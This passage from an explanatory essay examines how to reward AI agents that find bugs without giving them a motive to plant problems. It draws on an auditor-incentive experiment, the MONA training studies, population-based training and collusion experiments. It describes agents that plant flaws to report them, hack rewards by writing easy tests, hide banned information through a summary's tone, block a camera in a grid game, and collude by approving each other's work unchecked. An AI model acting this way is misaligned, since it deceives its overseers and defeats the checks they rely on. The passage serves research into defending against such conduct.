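- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the usual price of about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
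- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the whole effect. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay change helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

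These auditors had been hiding problems to please their clients, whereas a finder rewarded for each finding has an incentive to report too many. The same safeguards should help with both, since repeating a measurement can show that a reading was too high or too low. But the Gujarat formula averaged the differences across pollutants, so an auditor who overstated one and understated another could still look accurate. To avoid this, a company that re-checks bug reports should count invented and missed problems separately.

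Re-checking a finding would not reveal that the finder had caused the problem. If an auditor had secretly damaged a factory's filter, the engineering college would also have measured high pollution when it re-checked. The flat fee would have removed the auditor's reason to damage the filter, but a company that keeps paying a reward per finding doesn't have that protection.

Random assignment does more to discourage finders from preserving problems. In the payoff model, an agent that reviewed the same program in every round could earn 10,000 points by reporting symptoms instead of their cause. If the company picks one of ten finders at random for each later round, the first finder can expect to earn 1,900 points from the symptoms, assuming nobody else finds the cause. That is still more than the 1,000 points for reporting the cause. If all ten finders are copies of one model working towards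 a shared score, random assignment doesn't reduce the payoff from reporting symptoms.

### Training that ignores later rewards

Planting a problem usually takes at least two steps, because the agent must create the problem before reporting it. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the first step because it leads to the reward for the second. For example, an agent might lose 10 points for deleting an input check, then earn 1,000 for reporting the flaw one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the deletion has a return of 890 points (0.9 × 1,000 − 10).

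Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to break this connection. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training credits each step only with

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer has to make that estimate without seeing what the step leads to. If it thinks the deletion is pointless and gives it 0 points, the deletion scores −10 and training discourages it. The overseer doesn't need to realise that the deletion is sabotage. But if it mistakes the deletion for useful tidying and gives it 20 points, training will encourage it.

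Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that this kind of training gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. They then compare it with ordinary training in three settings.

The setting closest to planting was a programming task. A language model earned one reward for writing correct tests for a problem, then another for writing code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. The model tried this strategy under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

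In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to decide on the loan. Ordinary training taught it to hint at the nationality through the summary's tone, but MONA did not. The third setting was a simple grid game in which a camera ended the game once the agent had pushed a box into a hole, so the agent could score twice by blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that a neural network cheated this way 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA.

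The programming result is encouraging because the model used its first step to make a reward easier to get in the second, as a model that plants problems would. But it did this by weakening a test, not by creating a fault to report, so MONA has not been tested against planting itself.

MONA can't help if the agent can cheat in one step. An agent can invent a bug just by filing a false report, and one that can edit the code and file the report in a single action could also plant a bug. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from training. A trained model told to find twenty vulnerabilities might still plan several steps ahead.

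The overseer also has to avoid judging steps by their results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers judged each step by what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the hidden hints about nationality came back. A company would make the same mistake if it approved an agent's edits based on how many accepted bug reports followed.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't see the value of in advance. For example, a finder might need to run a series of odd-looking tests to expose a deep flaw. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

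Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid game with a learned model's predictions of approval. The best agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, so it may have had too little practice to learn either the task or the cheat.

### How selection can bring the incentive back

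Short-sighted training can also fail if developers then choose among the resulting models by their scores. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a simple game in which an agent could give up half a point in each round to gain a full point in the next. A short-sighted agent should never do this, and with basic training the agents almost never did.

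The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring ones. In large groups, the agents now often gave up the half point for a better next round. Agents that happened to do this scored higher, so the outer loop copied them, even though each agent's own training still ignored future rounds.

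A company that trained twenty short-sighted finders and kept the ones with the most accepted reports could do the same by accident. If one of them tended to break code and report the damage, it would have a good chance of being kept. The company could avoid this by comparing the finders only on saved programs that they can't change.

To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues kept moving the agents between copies of the game, so that one agent's investment benefited the next. Randomly assigning auditors has a similar effect. Moving the agents mostly worked in the simple game, although agents in small groups still invested up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where the outer loop had led the recommender to change its users' interests faster. These were toy experiments about influencing later rewards, and none of the agents looked for problems.

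### Collusion between author and finder

Separating the roles fails if the author and the finder cooperate. The author could leave a flaw for the finder to report. Two copies of the same model might not even need to exchange messages to do this, because the author could put the flaw where it would itself look first, and the finder would probably look there too. Giving each role its own reward, as in the debate experiments, removes part of the motive to cooperate.

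Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied a milder kind of cooperation, in which two agents approve each other's work without checking it properly. Each agent decided whether a Python function had a bug and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules let an agent accept only if it had seen the other's complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, but the agents could exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages, so they should always have rejected. Accepting usually earned more reward, because the work was usually right. The game comes from Shi and colleagues (2026), who, according to Cahyono, saw agents collude in 94% of runs across ten models.

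Cahyono waited until a pair had accepted each other's work twice, then changed one thing at a time:

- Told that the reward had stopped, pairs of the three models tested still accepted each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes.
- When a fresh agent running a different model replaced one partner and the reward continued, the collusion resumed within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Without the reward, a fresh agent of the same model never joined in.
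- Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case. Erasing only part of them usually didn't.

In a last test, Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and made one agent's work faulty. The colluding agents accepted only 2 of 135 faulty submissions. They had learned to ignore a rule they couldn't satisfy, but they didn't cover for faults they could see. The experiment is good evidence that such a habit can outlast the reward that caused it, but much weaker evidence that an author and a finder would plant bugs together. It also suggests that a company that catches two agents colluding should clear both agents' memories rather than replace only one agent.

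### What a different model adds

Using different models for the two roles should make silent coordination harder. It may also reduce the shared mistakes that make a second check less useful.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether adding a different model as a reviewer catches more errors, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. A weaker model from another company was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. Song also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of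 tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Having a different model review the work can make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed and rewrote each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Claude's reviews raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that worked from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's reviews lowered the share for Claude's programs from 91.4% to 82.8%, repairing 3 programs and breaking 13. A reviewer that could only comment would not have broken any programs directly.

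Both experiments measured how well reviewers catch errors when neither side is trying to deceive the other, so they don't test collusion or planting problems for profit. A different model would help against planting mainly by reviewing each change before the company accepts it.
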